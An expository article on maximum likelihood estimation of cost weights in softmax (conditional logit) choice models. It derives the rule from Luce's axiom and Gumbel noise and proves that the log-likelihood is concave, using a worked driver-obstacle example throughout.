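# Inferring Cost Weights from Observed Choices by Maximum Likelihood, and Why the Log-Likelihood Is Concave

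## From observed choices to a model with unknown weights

Estimating cost weights from choices is a problem in statistics and economics. An observer watches a person repeatedly choose one action from a short list and tries to work out how much each drawback mattered to that person. For example, a commuter chooses among car, bus and train, which differ in fare and travel time. A driver who meets an obstacle chooses among steering movements, which differ in how close they bring the car to the obstacle and how much effort they take. The observer can measure the fares, times and distances and see which action the person chooses, but cannot see the rate at which the commuter trades time for money or the driver trades safety for ease.

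The usual method is to write down a formula that links those hidden rates to the probability of each pick, then look for the rates that make the recorded picks most probable. This is called maximum likelihood estimation. In one widely used formula, costs add up and the softmax rule makes lower-cost actions more probable. The function to maximise is then concave, so it has no false peaks where a search could get stuck.

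### Situations, actions and additive cost

A situation x is what the observer records about the moment of choice. For a driver, this is the car's position, speed and heading, and the obstacle's position. In each situation, the chooser picks an action from a finite list u₁, …, u_N, called the action set. The observer assumes this list. A real steering wheel turns continuously, so a finite list only approximates the driver's options.

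A feature is a known number attached to an action in a situation. Some features describe where an action leads. Write x′(u) for the state that the chooser reaches by taking action u and holding it for a fixed preview time, and f₁(x′(u)), f₂(x′(u)) and so on for the features of that state, such as closeness to the obstacle. Other features, g₁(u), g₂(u) and so on, describe the action itself, such as the steering effort it takes. Each feature has a weight, an unknown number that converts the feature into a common currency of cost. With weights pⱼ on the features of the future state and qᵢ on the features of the action, the total is

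cost(u) = Σⱼ pⱼ fⱼ(x′(u)) + Σᵢ qᵢ gᵢ(u).

A total of this kind is called an additive cost, and θ is the vector of its weights. The split into future risk and present effort follows *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields* (2022) by Jensen, Luster and colleagues, who fitted it to people steering around obstacles in a driving simulator. The cost only has to be linear in the weights, so a feature can be a squared distance, an exponential of a distance, or anything else the observer can compute without knowing the weights.

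We use an invented case, the obstacle example, for the arithmetic. A driver meets the same obstacle ten times and each time goes straight on, swerves gently or swerves hard. The two features are risk and effort, with weights p and q.

| Action | Risk | Effort | Cost | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 2 | 0 | 2p | 2 |
| Gentle swerve | 1 | 1 | p + q | 6 |
| Hard swerve | 0 | 3 | 3q | 2 |

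If the driver always took the lowest-cost action, all ten picks would be the same unless some costs tied exactly. A tie among all three actions requires 2p = p + q = 3q, which holds only when p and q are both zero. So a strict cost minimiser with any concern for risk or effort could not have produced this record, in which all three actions appear. Real records nearly always contain choices that strict minimisation can't explain, so the model has to assign probabilities to the actions.

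### The softmax rule

The softmax model makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of minus its cost:

P(u | x) = exp(−cost(u)) / Σₖ exp(−cost(uₖ)).

The minus sign makes lower-cost actions more probable, and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing one probability by another cancels the denominator, so the odds of action a against action b are exp(cost(b) − cost(a)). The probabilities therefore depend only on differences in cost, and adding the same amount to every action's cost leaves them unchanged. An action whose cost is one unit lower than another's is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable.

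The formula has several names. Econometricians call it conditional logit, and researchers in language processing call it the conditional log-likelihood model (Reverdy and Leonard, 2015, *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions*). It is also called multinomial logit and Boltzmann rationality. According to *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026), it is the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward.

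Many other functions can turn costs into probabilities, so using the exponential needs justification. Psychologists derived it from a condition on observable choice frequencies, and economists derived it from a condition on unobservable noise.

### Luce's axiom

The condition on frequencies comes from the American psychologist Duncan Luce, who published it in the late 1950s. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) states that, for any set B inside A and any option a in B, the probability of choosing a from A equals the probability that the choice from A falls in B, times the probability of choosing a when only B is on offer. Equivalently, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Suppose a driver swerves gently three times as often as going straight. If a new wall beside the road rules out the hard swerve, the driver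 will keep to that ratio, now with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25.

The formula follows in a few lines, provided that every option has some positive chance. Pick any action r as a reference and let v(a) be the odds of a against r when only those two are available. Bringing in further options leaves these odds alone. So in any set that contains a, b and r, P(a)/P(r) = v(a) and P(b)/P(r) = v(b), and hence P(a)/P(b) = v(a)/v(b). The same ratio holds in a set without r, because one could add r without disturbing it. Since the probabilities in a set A sum to one,

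P(a | A) = v(a) / Σ v(b), with the sum running over every b in A.

Every positive number is the exponential of something, so one may write v(a) = exp(−c(a)). At this stage the exponential is mere notation. It gains content when c(a) has to be a cost measured independently of the choices, and for that the derivation needs one more assumption, which Pitis makes explicit: the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values. Let ψ(d) be the odds in favour of an action that is cheaper by d. With three actions the odds of the first against the third are the odds of the first against the second times those of the second against the third, so

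ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂).

The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β. Deriving the equation requires a third action, so with only two actions, many other increasing functions would also work.

Luce later called the axiom "a canon of probabilistic rationality". The axiom is demanding, and it fails in known cases, above all when two options are near-copies of each other. The obstacle example cannot test it, because the driver always faces the same three actions and any three positive probabilities fit Luce's formula. The classical theorems assume that the observer sees choices from every possible set, or at least from every pair, but real records seldom include either. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus*, worked out what the rule requires of choice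 probabilities for an arbitrary collection of sets, with zero probabilities allowed.

### Noise in the values

The other defence is older and comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 was studying how people compare stimuli. In his account, each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Thurstone assumed that the disturbances were normally distributed, which gives the probit model when there are two options. With more than two, models with normal noise generally have no convenient formula for the choice probabilities. McFadden's survey *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) describes this as a main obstacle to using such models.

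Using the Gumbel distribution for the noise removes the difficulty. Suppose the disturbances are independent and each is below t with probability exp(−exp(−t)). The density is bell-shaped, with a longer tail on the right. (The distribution is also called the type I extreme value or double exponential distribution, and McFadden in 1976 called it the Weibull.) Let action k have the value −cost(uₖ) plus its disturbance, and suppose the chooser takes the action with the highest value. We want the probability that the chooser takes action i.

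Write wₖ = exp(−cost(uₖ)), let W be the sum of all the wₖ, and for a given level t put s = exp(−t). Then:

- The value of a rival action j stays below t with probability exp(−wⱼ s).
- The value of action i has density wᵢ s exp(−wᵢ s) at t.
- Because the disturbances are independent, these terms multiply. The density for "action i comes out at t and every rival below it" is wᵢ s exp(−W s).

Integrating over all t gives the probability of winning. Since dt = −ds/s, the factor s cancels:

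P(uᵢ) = ∫₀^∞ wᵢ exp(−W s) ds = wᵢ / W = exp(−cost(uᵢ)) / Σₖ exp(−cost(uₖ)).

This is exactly the softmax rule. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* gives a proof that explains a little more of why it works. The maximum of several independent Gumbel variables with the same spread is also a Gumbel variable, so we can replace all the rivals of action i with a single "best rival". Its value is centred on the logarithm of the sum of the rivals' exponentials, known as log-sum-exp. We then only need to compare action i with this best rival, and the difference between two such Gumbel variables follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is the S-shaped curve used in logistic regression.

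The two defences took some time to connect. Luce had already noticed that for pairs his axiom gave almost the same predictions as Thurstone's normal model. The economist Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that the axiom is consistent with maximising a random utility, and Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley then found that Gumbel noise produces the probabilities the axiom requires for sets of any size. Train (2003), in *Logit*, credits the economist Daniel McFadden with completing the analysis in 1974 by proving the converse, that the softmax formula implies Gumbel noise. McFadden's proof needed a technical assumption called translation completeness on top of Luce's axioms, according to the lecture slides in the University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023). Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that choices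 between pairs don't determine the noise distribution, because other, rather odd distributions produce the same pairwise probabilities. Once the choices include sets of three, the noise must be Gumbel.

The two arguments support the same formula but leave open what the randomness is. According to *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000), Thurstone and Luce treated individual choice as random in itself. McFadden treated each person as a consistent maximiser and attributed the randomness to the analyst's ignorance of what that person cares about. He pointed out that the two readings are formally equivalent. One person who draws fresh tastes at each choice looks the same in the data as a crowd of people with fixed but differing tastes who choose once each. But the weights belong to the person under the first reading, while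 under the second they describe the tastes that a population has in common. For ten choices by one driver at one obstacle, McFadden's reading requires that something unrecorded changed between encounters, perhaps the glare or the driver's attention.

McFadden's version turned the formula into a working tool. His *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974, gave the model its econometric name. In the same years, he applied it to the Bay Area Rapid Transit line around San Francisco, which planners expected to carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed commuters before the line opened, fitted weights to their current choices and forecast 6.3 percent. The figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. McFadden later conceded in ACCESS Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both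 how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would take the bus once the trains were running. The model had forecast the total accurately with at least one trade-off wrong, which matters to anyone who wants the weights themselves and not only the predictions.

### Scale

The constant β that appeared in Luce's derivation is the scale of the model. Written out, the softmax rule with a scale is

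P(u | x) = exp(−β cost(u)) / Σₖ exp(−β cost(uₖ)).

The parameter β sets how consistently the chooser takes the lowest-cost action. AI researchers call it an inverse temperature, a term from physics. In the random-utility account, β sets the amount of noise, and each disturbance has a standard deviation of π/(β√6), or about 1.28 when β is 1.

With p = 3 and q = 2 in the obstacle example, going straight costs 6, the gentle swerve 5 and the hard swerve 6. The driver swerves gently with probability 0.36 at β = 0.1, 0.58 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 5. As β falls to zero, the costs stop mattering and each of N actions gets probability 1/N. As β grows without limit, the model becomes strict minimisation, with all the probability on the cheapest action. Bierlaire notes that actions tied for cheapest share this probability equally.

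We cannot estimate the scale β separately from the weights using choices alone, because β appears only multiplied by the weights. A driver with weights 3 and 2 and a scale of 2 behaves exactly like a driver with weights 6 and 4 and a scale of 1. The common convention is to set β = 1 and let the weights absorb the scale. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether large fitted weights come from strong concerns or from steady behaviour. The ratio p/q does not have this ambiguity, at least within one model fitted to one person.

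### Likelihood and log-likelihood

Suppose the record holds M observations, each consisting of a situation xᵢ and the action uᵢ that the chooser took there. The model assigns each choice a probability P(uᵢ | xᵢ) that depends on the weights θ. If the choices are independent given the situations and weights, the probability of the whole record is the product P(u₁ | x₁) × P(u₂ | x₂) × … × P(u_M | x_M). This product, as a function of θ with the record held fixed, is the likelihood. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that makes it largest.

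In practice everyone works with its logarithm. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the log-likelihood is

L(θ) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | xᵢ),

and since the logarithm is an increasing function, the same θ maximises both. Part of the reason is numerical. A thousand choices among three equally probable actions have a joint probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁷, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero, while its logarithm is an unremarkable −1,099. The sum is also far easier to analyse, because each observation contributes its own separate term. Under the softmax rule with β = 1 that term is

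log P(uᵢ | xᵢ) = −cost(uᵢ) − log Σₖ exp(−cost(uₖ)),

where the sum runs over the actions available in situation xᵢ. The first part is minus the cost of the action taken. The second is minus the log-sum-exp of the negated costs of everything on offer.

### The obstacle example, solved exactly

For the ten choices at the obstacle the log-likelihood is

L(p, q) = 2 log P(straight) + 6 log P(gentle) + 2 log P(hard).

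If p = q = 0, the driver cares about neither risk nor effort. All three costs are zero, so each action has probability 1/3 and L = 10 ln(1/3) = −10.99. Setting both weights to 1 makes the costs 2, 2 and 3 and improves the fit slightly, raising L to −10.62.

The best weights do not require a search. For counts of 2, 6 and 2, no assignment of three probabilities, from this model or any other, gives a higher value of L than the observed shares 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If some p and q reproduce those shares, they must be the maximum. Reproducing the shares means matching the odds, and under the softmax rule the logarithm of the odds is a difference in costs. The driver swerved gently three times as often as going straight, and swerved hard exactly as often as going straight, so

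2p − (p + q) = p − q = ln(6/2) = ln 3,

2p − 3q = ln(2/2) = 0.

The second equation gives p = 1.5q. Substituting this into the first gives q = 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.20 and p = 3 ln 3 ≈ 3.30. The costs are then 6.59, 5.49 and 6.59, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, as required, and L = 4 ln 0.2 + 6 ln 0.6 = −9.50. The record is about 4.4 times as probable under these weights as under zero weights. Doubling both weights overshoots, because the gentle swerve then has a probability of more than 80 percent and the four other choices become much less probable.

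| p | q | P(straight) | P(gentle) | P(hard) | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −10.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | −10.62 |
| 3.30 | 2.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −9.50 |
| 6.59 | 4.39 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 | −10.80 |

On this estimate the driver treats one unit of risk as being as bad as one and a half units of effort.

The exact solution depends on having as many weights as free odds. Three probabilities that sum to one leave two free odds, which give two equations for the two weights. With a second obstacle that has different features, the same two weights have to account for four odds, and in general no pair of weights will reproduce them all. The maximum is then a compromise among the observations. It usually has no formula, so the observer has to find it numerically.

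## Why the log-likelihood is concave

With additive costs and the softmax rule, the log-likelihood L(θ) is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. A numerical search for the best weights, which adjusts θ until no small step increases L, therefore cannot stop at a lower local maximum, as it could if L were not concave.

A function L is concave if, for any two points θ₁ and θ₂ and any number λ between 0 and 1,

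L(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) ≥ λL(θ₁) + (1 − λ)L(θ₂).

The right-hand side is the height of the chord, the straight line that joins two points of the graph. A concave function never lies below its chords and a convex function never lies above them, so f is convex exactly when −f is concave. Linear functions lie on their chords, so they are both concave and convex.

*Convex Optimization*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, gives the standard argument that a local optimum is also global, adapted here from minima to maxima. Suppose θ₁ is a local maximum of L, but L(θ₂) > L(θ₁) for some distant θ₂. Because L is concave, its value at any point strictly between θ₁ and θ₂ is at least a weighted average of L(θ₁) and L(θ₂), and so is greater than L(θ₁). Some of these points are arbitrarily close to θ₁, which contradicts the assumption that θ₁ is a local maximum.

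### One observation

Take a single situation with actions u₁, …, u_N and put all the features of action uₖ, those of the future state and those of the action itself, into one vector φₖ. The cost of the action is then θ·φₖ, where the dot means "multiply each weight by its feature and add up". Let o be the feature vector of the action that the chooser took. In this notation, the log-probability of one choice becomes

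log P = −θ·o − log Σₖ exp(−θ·φₖ).

The first term is linear in the weights. The second is minus the log-sum-exp of N linear functions of the weights. *On the Estimation of Multinomial Logit and Nested Logit Models* (Pham, Mai and Hoang, 2025) starts from the same decomposition, with the signs reversed because it uses utilities instead of costs.

If the driver in the obstacle example swerves gently, the log-probability is

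log P(gentle) = −(p + q) − log(exp(−2p) + exp(−p − q) + exp(−3q)).

The log-sum-exp term is the same whichever action the driver takes. Adding up all ten choices therefore gives

L(p, q) = −10p − 12q − 10 log(exp(−2p) + exp(−p − q) + exp(−3q)),

where 10 and 12 are the total risk and the total effort of the chosen actions. The driver's behaviour enters the formula only through these two totals.

### The theorem

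Theorem. Suppose that every situation has a known, finite action set, every action has known features, costs are additive, and the scale is a fixed positive number. Then L is concave in the weights, whichever actions the chooser took.

In *Choice with multiple alternatives*, Bierlaire credits the result to McFadden's 1974 paper. Jensen and colleagues prove it for their model of drivers. The proof has four steps.

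1. Log-sum-exp is a convex function of its arguments z₁, …, z_N. This is the only step that takes real work, and three proofs of it follow below.
2. A convex function of a linear map is convex. Here the arguments are zₖ = −θ·φₖ. Because they are linear in θ, the weights λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂ produce the arguments λz(θ₁) + (1 − λ)z(θ₂). The convexity inequality for z is therefore also the convexity inequality for θ.
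3. A linear function minus a convex function is concave. The term −θ·o lies exactly on its chords, and minus the log-sum-exp lies on or above its chords, so their sum lies on or above its chords too. This makes the log-probability of one choice concave.
4. A sum of concave functions is concave. Each of the M observations satisfies the concavity inequality for the same θ₁, θ₂ and λ, and adding up the M inequalities gives the inequality for L.

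In the obstacle example, we can compare L with the chord joining its values at zero weights and at the maximum. These values are −10.99 and −9.50, so the middle of the chord has height −10.24. The weights halfway between are p ≈ 1.65 and q ≈ 1.10. They give costs of 3.30, 2.75 and 3.30, probabilities of 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27, and an L of −9.87. This is 0.37 above the chord, as the theorem requires.

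### Convexity from second derivatives

The usual proof that log-sum-exp is convex uses second derivatives. A function of several variables is convex if it is convex along every straight line, and it is convex along a line if its second derivative along that line is never negative. *Convex Functions* (Ma, 2026) proves this test from Taylor's theorem.

Write f(z) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ). The derivative with respect to zₖ is

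∂f/∂zₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) = πₖ,

which is the softmax probability of action k. Differentiating again gives πₖ(1 − πₖ) when the second derivative is with respect to the same zₖ, and −πₖπⱼ when it is with respect to a different zⱼ. These numbers form the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian,

H = diag(π) − ππᵀ,

where diag(π) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ππᵀ contains all the products πₖπⱼ. Along a line in the direction v, the second derivative of f is

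vᵀHv = Σₖ πₖvₖ² − (Σₖ πₖvₖ)².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ aₖbₖ)² ≤ (Σ aₖ²)(Σ bₖ²). If aₖ = √πₖ and bₖ = √πₖ vₖ, this becomes (Σ πₖvₖ)² ≤ Σ πₖvₖ², because the probabilities sum to one. So vᵀHv is never negative, and f is convex.

The same expression is the variance of a random number that equals vₖ with probability πₖ, so it can't be negative. An appendix to *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (2011), a paper on medical diagnosis, finishes the proof this way. The variance also shows why log-sum-exp bends most along v when the probability is spread over actions with very different vₖ, and hardly at all when one action has nearly all the probability.

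With the best-fitting probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 from the obstacle example, the matrix is

| | Straight on | Gentle swerve | Hard swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.16 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Gentle swerve | −0.12 | 0.24 | −0.12 |
| Hard swerve | −0.04 | −0.12 | 0.16 |

Every row sums to zero, so the curvature in the direction (1, 1, 1) is zero. Raising all the arguments by the same amount raises log-sum-exp by exactly that amount, so the function is linear in this direction. Log-sum-exp is convex, but therefore not strictly convex. In the choice model, moving in this direction corresponds to adding the same cost to every action, which does not change the probabilities.

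### Convexity from Hölder's inequality

A proof without derivatives works directly from the definition. Hölder's inequality generalises Cauchy–Schwarz. For non-negative numbers aₖ and bₖ and any λ strictly between 0 and 1,

Σ aₖbₖ ≤ (Σ aₖ^(1/λ))^λ (Σ bₖ^(1/(1−λ)))^(1−λ).

Take two sets of arguments y and z, and put aₖ = exp(λyₖ) and bₖ = exp((1 − λ)zₖ). The powers cancel and leave

Σ exp(λyₖ + (1 − λ)zₖ) ≤ (Σ exp yₖ)^λ (Σ exp zₖ)^(1−λ).

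Taking logarithms of both sides gives f(λy + (1 − λ)z) ≤ λf(y) + (1 − λ)f(z), which is the definition of convexity.

Hölder's inequality also holds for integrals, so the argument applies to a continuous range of actions, such as every possible angle of a steering wheel, as long as the integrals are finite. The log-likelihood in *SLGP* (2026), which describes software for estimating probability densities, has an integral in place of the sum and is concave for the same reason.

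The proof also shows exactly where the log-probability is straight. Hölder's inequality becomes an equality only when the numbers exp yₖ are proportional to the numbers exp zₖ, which means that yₖ − zₖ is the same for every k. A Carnegie Mellon University homework sheet has students work out what this means for a general class of models that includes softmax. For choices, the log-probability is straight between two weight vectors θ₁ and θ₂ exactly when (θ₁ − θ₂)·φₖ is the same for every available action. Switching from one vector to the other then adds the same constant to every action's cost, which leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the observed choice cannot distinguish the two vectors.

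### Convexity from a maximum over distributions

Log-sum-exp is also the answer to a small optimisation problem. Let r be any probability distribution over the N actions and let H(r) = −Σ rₖ log rₖ be its entropy, a measure of how evenly the distribution spreads its probability. Then

log Σₖ exp(zₖ) = max over r of { Σₖ rₖzₖ + H(r) },

and the distribution that attains the maximum is the softmax distribution π.

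To prove this, note that log πₖ = zₖ − f(z), so zₖ = f(z) + log πₖ. Substituting this into the expression in braces gives

Σₖ rₖzₖ + H(r) = f(z) − Σₖ rₖ log(rₖ/πₖ).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between r and π. Since log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, the negative of the divergence satisfies Σ rₖ log(πₖ/rₖ) ≤ Σ (πₖ − rₖ) ≤ 0, so the divergence is never negative. It is zero only when r = π. The expression in braces therefore never exceeds f(z), and it equals f(z) when r = π.

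For each fixed r, the expression in braces is a linear function of z plus a constant, so its graph is a plane. Log-sum-exp is the maximum of these functions over all distributions r. Between any two points y and z, each plane coincides with its own chord, which lies on or below the chord of log-sum-exp. Their maximum therefore also lies on or below that chord, so log-sum-exp is convex. This argument does not depend on the formula for entropy. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) replaces entropy with other functions of r and obtains a family of smooth maxima, all of them convex, but only entropy gives log-sum-exp and therefore the log-likelihood of the softmax model.

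Entropy lies between 0, for a distribution concentrated on one action, and log N, for an even spread. This gives the bounds

max(z) ≤ log Σₖ exp(zₖ) ≤ max(z) + log N.

*On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017) derives the bounds on log-sum-exp by comparing the sum with its largest term. Because of these bounds, some writers on optimisation call log-sum-exp itself the "softmax".

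With zₖ = −cost(uₖ), the maximisation shows that the chooser's softmax probabilities minimise expected cost minus entropy. In the obstacle example at the best weights, the expected cost is 5.93 and the entropy is 0.95, a difference of 4.98. Always swerving gently has a lower expected cost but no entropy, so the difference is 5.49. Choosing evenly among the three actions has an expected cost of 6.23 and an entropy of 1.10, a difference of 5.13. If the scale β is not 1, the entropy is multiplied by 1/β. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses this version, with the temperature T = 1/β, to describe how a language model picks its next word. The identity holds for any softmax probabilities, so we can use it without assuming that drivers care about entropy.

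### The gradient

The gradient is the vector of first derivatives of L, one for each weight. For a single observation, the linear term −θ·o contributes −o. For the log-sum-exp term, the chain rule multiplies each πₖ by the derivative of zₖ = −θ·φₖ, which is −φₖ. The two minus signs cancel and leave Σ πₖφₖ, the average feature vector of the actions under the model's probabilities. Summing over the observations,

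∇L(θ) = Σᵢ (mᵢ(θ) − oᵢ),

where mᵢ(θ) contains the features that the model expects in situation i and oᵢ contains the features of the action that the chooser took. For the utilities that Bierlaire and Pham and colleagues use, the signs reverse and the gradient is observed minus expected.

The formula can be read as a correction to the weights. If the model predicts more effort than the driver actually used, effort must deter the driver more than its weight implies, and raising that weight increases L. With zero weights in the obstacle example, the model predicts a total risk of 10 and a total effort of 13.33 over ten encounters. The observed totals are 10 and 12, so the gradient is (0, 1.33), and at first only raising the weight on effort increases L.

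At p = q = 1, the model's expected risk is 12.67 and its expected effort is 8.88, and the gradient is (2.67, −3.12). Lowering q from there would raise L, even though the best q is 2.20, because the derivative with respect to q holds p fixed, and p is far too low here.

At a maximum the gradient is zero, so the total expected features equal the total observed features. Bierlaire states this as a property of the fitted model, in which the average of each attribute over the chosen alternatives is the same as in the sample. At the best weights for the obstacle example, the expected risk per encounter is 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1 and the expected effort is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.2, which over ten encounters match the observed totals of 10 and 12. Because the log-likelihood is concave, the converse also holds, and any weights at which the totals match are a maximum. A concave function never rises above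 its tangent plane, and at such weights the tangent plane is level.

Matching totals is a weaker requirement than matching every choice frequency. In the obstacle example, the fitted model matches both because there are two weights and two free odds. With many situations, the fitted model still matches the total risk and effort over the whole record, but it may get the frequencies in each situation wrong.

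### The Hessian

Differentiating the gradient once more gives the Hessian of L. The observed features oᵢ are constants and disappear. The derivative of πₖ with respect to the weights is −πₖ(φₖ − m), where m is the average Σ πⱼφⱼ. For one observation, the second derivatives are therefore

−Σₖ πₖ(φₖ − m)(φₖ − m)ᵀ.

This is minus the covariance matrix of the features when the model draws the action. For the whole record,

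∇²L(θ) = −Σᵢ Covᵢ(θ).

The second derivative of L along a direction v is minus the sum of the variances of v·φₖ. It is never positive, which proves again that L is concave, and its magnitude measures how sharply L curves along v.

At the best weights in the obstacle example, the variance of risk is 0.4, the variance of effort is 0.96 and their covariance is −0.6. Ten observations give

| | p | q |
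|---|---|---|
| p | −4.0 | 6.0 |
| q | 6.0 | −9.6 |

Concavity requires only that vᵀ∇²L v ≤ 0 for every direction v, so the positive off-diagonal entries are consistent with it. In the direction (1, 1), the second derivative is −4 + 6 + 6 − 9.6 = −1.6. In the direction (3, 2), it is only −2.4, even though that vector is about two and a half times as long. The log-likelihood is therefore fairly flat along the ridge, where both weights grow in proportion.

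The Hessian does not depend on which actions the chooser took. McFadden pointed this out in his 1976 survey and concluded that programs for fitting the model can be efficient. *SLGP* uses the same fact. Only one term of the gradient depends on the observed outcomes, so a program needs to compute the other terms only once for each distinct situation.

If the driver had swerved hard at all ten encounters, L would have a different slope but the same curvature at every θ. The curvature comes from the situations and features, so an observer can compute it for any supposed weights before anyone has driven. The concavity of L is therefore not evidence about the driver, since a record of dice rolls relabelled as steering choices would also produce a concave log-likelihood.

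McFadden, like Pham and colleagues, calls the log-likelihood *strictly* concave. Strict concavity requires a further condition on the features, because L is linear along any direction in which every variance is zero.

### What the proof takes as fixed

Each premise of the theorem has its own place in the proof.

- Known features. The vectors φₖ have to be constants when the weights vary. This is why Jensen and colleagues state their theorem for a fixed preview time: a different preview time leads to a different future state and so to different features. Their obstacle feature, exp(−distance²/d²), likewise needs a known d, which they set to the obstacle's diameter of 0.3 metres.
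- Cost linear in the weights. The chosen action enters L as minus its cost, which is concave if the cost is convex in the weights. The actions on offer enter through log-sum-exp, and by the composition rule that Boyd and colleagues give, this term is convex if minus each cost is convex, which requires the cost to be concave. An action that is both on offer and chosen has to meet both conditions, and only a linear function, plus perhaps a known constant, does.
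- Fixed scale. If β and θ are both unknown, the cost contains the product βθ, which is not linear in the two together. With any fixed β, including the usual β = 1, the theorem holds.
- Known action set. The sum inside the logarithm has to run over a definite list. The list may differ from one situation to the next, as it does for Pham and colleagues, who give each individual their own set of available alternatives.

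"Known" here means that the observer holds these things constant while varying the weights. Their values can be wrong. If the observer measures the distances badly, or leaves out an action that the driver was considering, the log-likelihood is that of the wrong model, but it is still concave and has no false peaks.

Jensen and colleagues also assume that the features are non-negative, which makes them easier to read as risks, but the proof doesn't use this assumption. They restrict the weights to non-negative values too. L is still concave under this restriction, because the segment between two non-negative weight vectors contains only non-negative vectors.

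The theorem holds however the features depend on the state or the action. For a driver with an obstacle straight ahead, the cost as a function of steering angle may have two local minima, one to the left and one to the right, so finding the lowest-cost angle could be hard. The observer doesn't have to solve that problem, because the observer works with a fixed list of angles whose features are already computed, and L is concave in the weights on those features.

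Economists routinely use this freedom. EPFL's lecture slides *Logit with multiple alternatives* replace travel time with its logarithm, and household income with the income left after a subsistence allowance for each person, or zero if nothing is left. McFadden notes that a weighted sum of enough suitable functions can approximate any smooth cost. Linearity in the weights therefore restricts the shape of the cost less than it first seems to, although each added function brings another weight to estimate.

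### Choices that depend on one another

The proof of concavity uses only the fact that L is a sum of terms of the form "linear minus log-sum-exp", so it does not require the choices to be independent.

Such sums also arise when choices depend on earlier ones. The probability of a sequence of choices is always the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. Suppose each of these conditional probabilities follows the softmax rule, with features that may include earlier choices. For example, a feature could be 1 if the action repeats the driver's previous action and 0 otherwise, so that a negative weight on it represents habit. At the third encounter, the second choice is already known, so the feature is a known number. L is therefore still concave in all the weights, including the one for habit.

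Statisticians have long used models of this kind. One is the multinomial autoregression, a softmax rule with past outcomes and outside variables in the exponent. *Iterations of dependent random maps and exogeneity in nonlinear dynamics* (2019) describes it as a classical model for categorical time series. The ecological study *A comparison of statistical models for short categorical or ordinal time series* also treats earlier responses as additional explanatory variables.

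In driving, past choices also affect later situations, since each steering movement changes where the car will be next. The full probability of the record then includes factors for how the car moves. If these factors do not depend on θ, they only add a constant to L, which does not change its shape.

Dependence makes it harder to show that maximum likelihood estimates approach the true values as the record grows. *On Categorical Time Series Models With Covariates* (2017) works out conditions under which they do. If the observer leaves out a dependence that exists, L is no longer the logarithm of the probability of the record. The simulator that Jensen and colleagues used stored the car's position and controls 60 times a second, so neighbouring entries are nearly identical. Treating them all as independent would leave L concave but make the record look far more informative than it is.

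### Whether another rule would do

One might suspect that many rules for turning costs into probabilities would give a concave log-likelihood. McFadden considers a natural family of them, in which the exponential gives way to some other positive, increasing function τ:

P(u) = τ(−cost(u)) / Σₖ τ(−cost(uₖ)).

He saw little gain in generality from the change, and a possibly considerable computational cost from losing what he called the "concave programming structure".

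A calculation with two actions shows why that structure disappears. Let a and b be minus the costs of the two actions, let the weights move a and b separately, and write h = log τ for a smooth τ that runs from zero to infinity. If the chooser takes the action with value a, then log P₁ = h(a) − log(exp h(a) + exp h(b)), and its second derivatives are

- with respect to a: P₂ (h″(a) − h′(a)² P₁),
- with respect to b: −P₂ (h″(b) + h′(b)² P₁).

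Concavity requires both second derivatives to be at most zero for all a and b. If we hold a fixed and let b grow, P₁ falls towards zero, and the second derivative with respect to a stays at or below zero only if h″(a) ≤ 0. If we hold b fixed and let a fall, P₁ again goes to zero, and the second derivative with respect to b stays at or below zero only if h″(b) ≥ 0. Both conditions apply at every point, so h″ is zero everywhere, h is a straight line and τ is an exponential.

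*Tail variation and separation in reference-ratio categorical regression* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) proves that, in a broad class of models built from the odds in two-way choices, the multinomial logit is the only one whose log-likelihood is concave for every possible set of features. The paper describes the drawback as exponential sensitivity to extreme cases. Models in the class that respond more mildly to very large cost differences do not have guaranteed concavity.

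Some rules outside this family also have concave log-likelihoods. The probit model with two actions is one example, because the logarithm of the normal distribution function is concave. The uniqueness result covers only rules that assign each action a positive number based on its own cost and then divide by the total.

### Concave, log-concave and single-peaked

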